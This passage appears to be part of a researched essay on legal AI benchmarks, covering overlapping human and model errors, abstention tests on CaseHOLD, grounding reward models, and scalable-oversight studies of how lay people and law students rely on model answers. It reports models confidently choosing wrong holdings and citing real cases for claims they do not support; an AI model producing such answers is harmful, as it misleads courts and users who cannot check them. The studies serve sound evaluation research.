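| They miss different questions | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose a lawyer and a model each answer eight of ten questions correctly. A benchmark would report 80 per cent for both, whether they missed the same two questions or different ones. If they missed the same two, the lawyer can't correct the model's mistakes from memory, and won't notice them if both chose the same wrong options. If they missed different questions, the lawyer knows the right answers to the two the model got wrong, but will also object to two of the model's correct answers, so somebody has to look up all four questions.

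Ten questions are too few to measure this overlap. If each reader's two mistakes fell at random, the chance of no shared mistakes would be 28 in 45 (62 per cent). A larger test would also have to record each reader's answer to each question, but JEC-QA reports its human results only as totals.

People and models make mistakes for partly different reasons. In the human test for *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, two participants answered 50 questions each and got 32 of the 100 wrong according to the key. They said answering so many in a row had made them overlook details, and they considered six of the 13 questions they commented on ambiguous. A model doesn't get tired, but if it has learned a rule wrongly, it can repeat the mistake for everyone who asks.

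Some mistakes are also harder to find than others. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (false statements generated by a model) by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. An exam score counts a made-up case and a misused real one the same, but anyone can catch the first by searching for it, while catching the second requires reading and understanding the case.

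### Knowing when to decline

A lawyer who doesn't know the relevant rule can say so and look it up. Multiple-choice exams don't reward admitting ignorance, because a blank answer and a wrong one both score zero.

Demir tested it on 5,314 items from CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose what that case decided (its "holding") from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the correct holding with a wrong one in 1,670 items. The test covered six ordinary language models and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Some of the results:

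| Share of items (%) | Correct in the original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |

Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate in the original test, but pplx-decider chose a wrong holding much more often when the right one was missing. Claude Haiku and GLM differed by a similar amount. Jev was the most cautious, but it also declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

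The two most accurate models also made partly different mistakes. With the sixth option available, Gemini chose a wrong holding for 18.4 per cent of the items in a held-out sample. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only where pplx-decider agreed, wrong choices fell to 9.4 per cent, but the share of items needlessly sent to a person rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. Requiring agreement is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary check, which seems very likely in a court filing.

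Demir ran the ordinary models with little reasoning. More reasoning might change the results, but not necessarily improve them. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general set of tests, counts a model as abstaining if it admits ignorance, expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. According to Lou and Shin, it found that training models to reason worsened abstention by 24 per cent on average.

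When a model answers from retrieved passages, as in JEC-QA, it also matters whether the model keeps to them. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, using 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with ten passages. In some versions one passage contained the answer, and in others none did, so the better response was to decline. Four models wrote answers, and another model labelled each answer for whether it was correct, complete and supported by the passages.

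The researchers then tested reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. Before any extra training, the small model Gemma 2-2B preferred the better of two answers 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Training on suitable examples improved results by up to 25.6 points, so models can learn to recognise supported answers much more reliably. However, a model produced the labels, and GPT-4o marked generously in the Polish study, which is a good reason to have lawyers check a sample of them.

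Franzone and colleagues labelled whether the passages supported an answer separately from whether it was correct, because an answer can follow the passages and still get the law wrong, as in JEC-QA's smuggling question. Telling a model to decline may not help then. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes earlier work in which this instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. It also notes that a model may need to answer some parts of a question and decline others.

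### The person who relies and the person who checks

Lay readers can also represent users who have to rely on a model's answer, and skilled readers those who can check it. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) explains that in most US states, a chatbot that applies the law to someone's particular situation breaks the rules on who may practise law. Nobody knows how often chatbots do this, and the article reports no empirical evidence on how good their advice is.

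Researchers can study reliance by having lay people work with a model and then comparing the result with an expert standard. They call this *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between the lay person's and the expert's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the lay person's role as supervising a model on a task that the person could not do or check without help.

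In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering knowledge questions and questions about long texts with limited time. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people working without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and offered a less encouraging explanation. Participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer the knowledge questions correctly. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That would improve the score without anyone detecting a mistake, and the benefit would shrink as models learn more of what people know.

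Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions so that the model's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 192 people answered alone, talked to a model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's original answer. Reading arguments for both options first helped people when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

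In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They did about as well on average, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

People with legal training did better in a more practical setting. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review Los Angeles debt cases that the court had decided for the creditor by default. They checked seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. Half of the reviews came from students with an AI assistant, which made a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the evidence from the case file.

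| Average accuracy (%) | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 55 | 75 | 71 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 73 | 75 | 74 |
| Worledge and colleagues | 88 | 93 | 94 |

(The second row uses the group without extra research advice.)

The students who used the assistant were also about 26 per cent faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. Their one-point lead over the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

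The law students may have done better because of their training, or because the assistant showed them where to look. Recchia's participants had neither advantage, and their questions were different. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give lay people and lawyers the same assistant and the same cases.

### Should benchmarks test people and AI together?

Some researchers think that comparing people with AI is the wrong goal. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing AI against people encourages developers to replace people and to neglect skills that matter in joint work, such as asking questions and expressing uncertainty. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that improving a model's standalone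 accuracy could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people had more trouble predicting when the model would fail.

This is a fair criticism of JEC-QA's design as a guide to practice, because an unaided exam score doesn't reflect how lawyers or lay people will use a model. Most lawyers who use one will read its answer before acting on it, and lay people will ask it questions that no examiner has edited.

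A high score for people working with an assistant is hard to interpret without the scores each gets alone. In the Los Angeles study, students with the assistant were right 88 per cent of the time about the last payment date and the time limit. Students alone scored 78 per cent and the assistant alone 87, so the assistant's answers alone would have given nearly all of the improvement. On whether the creditor had asked for more than the original claim allowed, students with the assistant scored 91 per cent, lower than the 93 per cent the assistant scored alone.

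Unaided scores may also help predict whether a person and a model will do better together than either would alone. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which human-AI teams tended to beat both members when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, a lawyer who outscores a model would gain from using it, while a lay person who scores below it might do best to accept its answers, including the wrong ones.

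Kulveit and colleagues would keep separate tests as a cheap first stage and reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. The software engineering trial they outline includes people alone and AI alone as two of its four conditions. A team's score applies only to one model in one interface, so researchers have to measure it again whenever either changes. They can reuse an unaided human score if the test stays the same.
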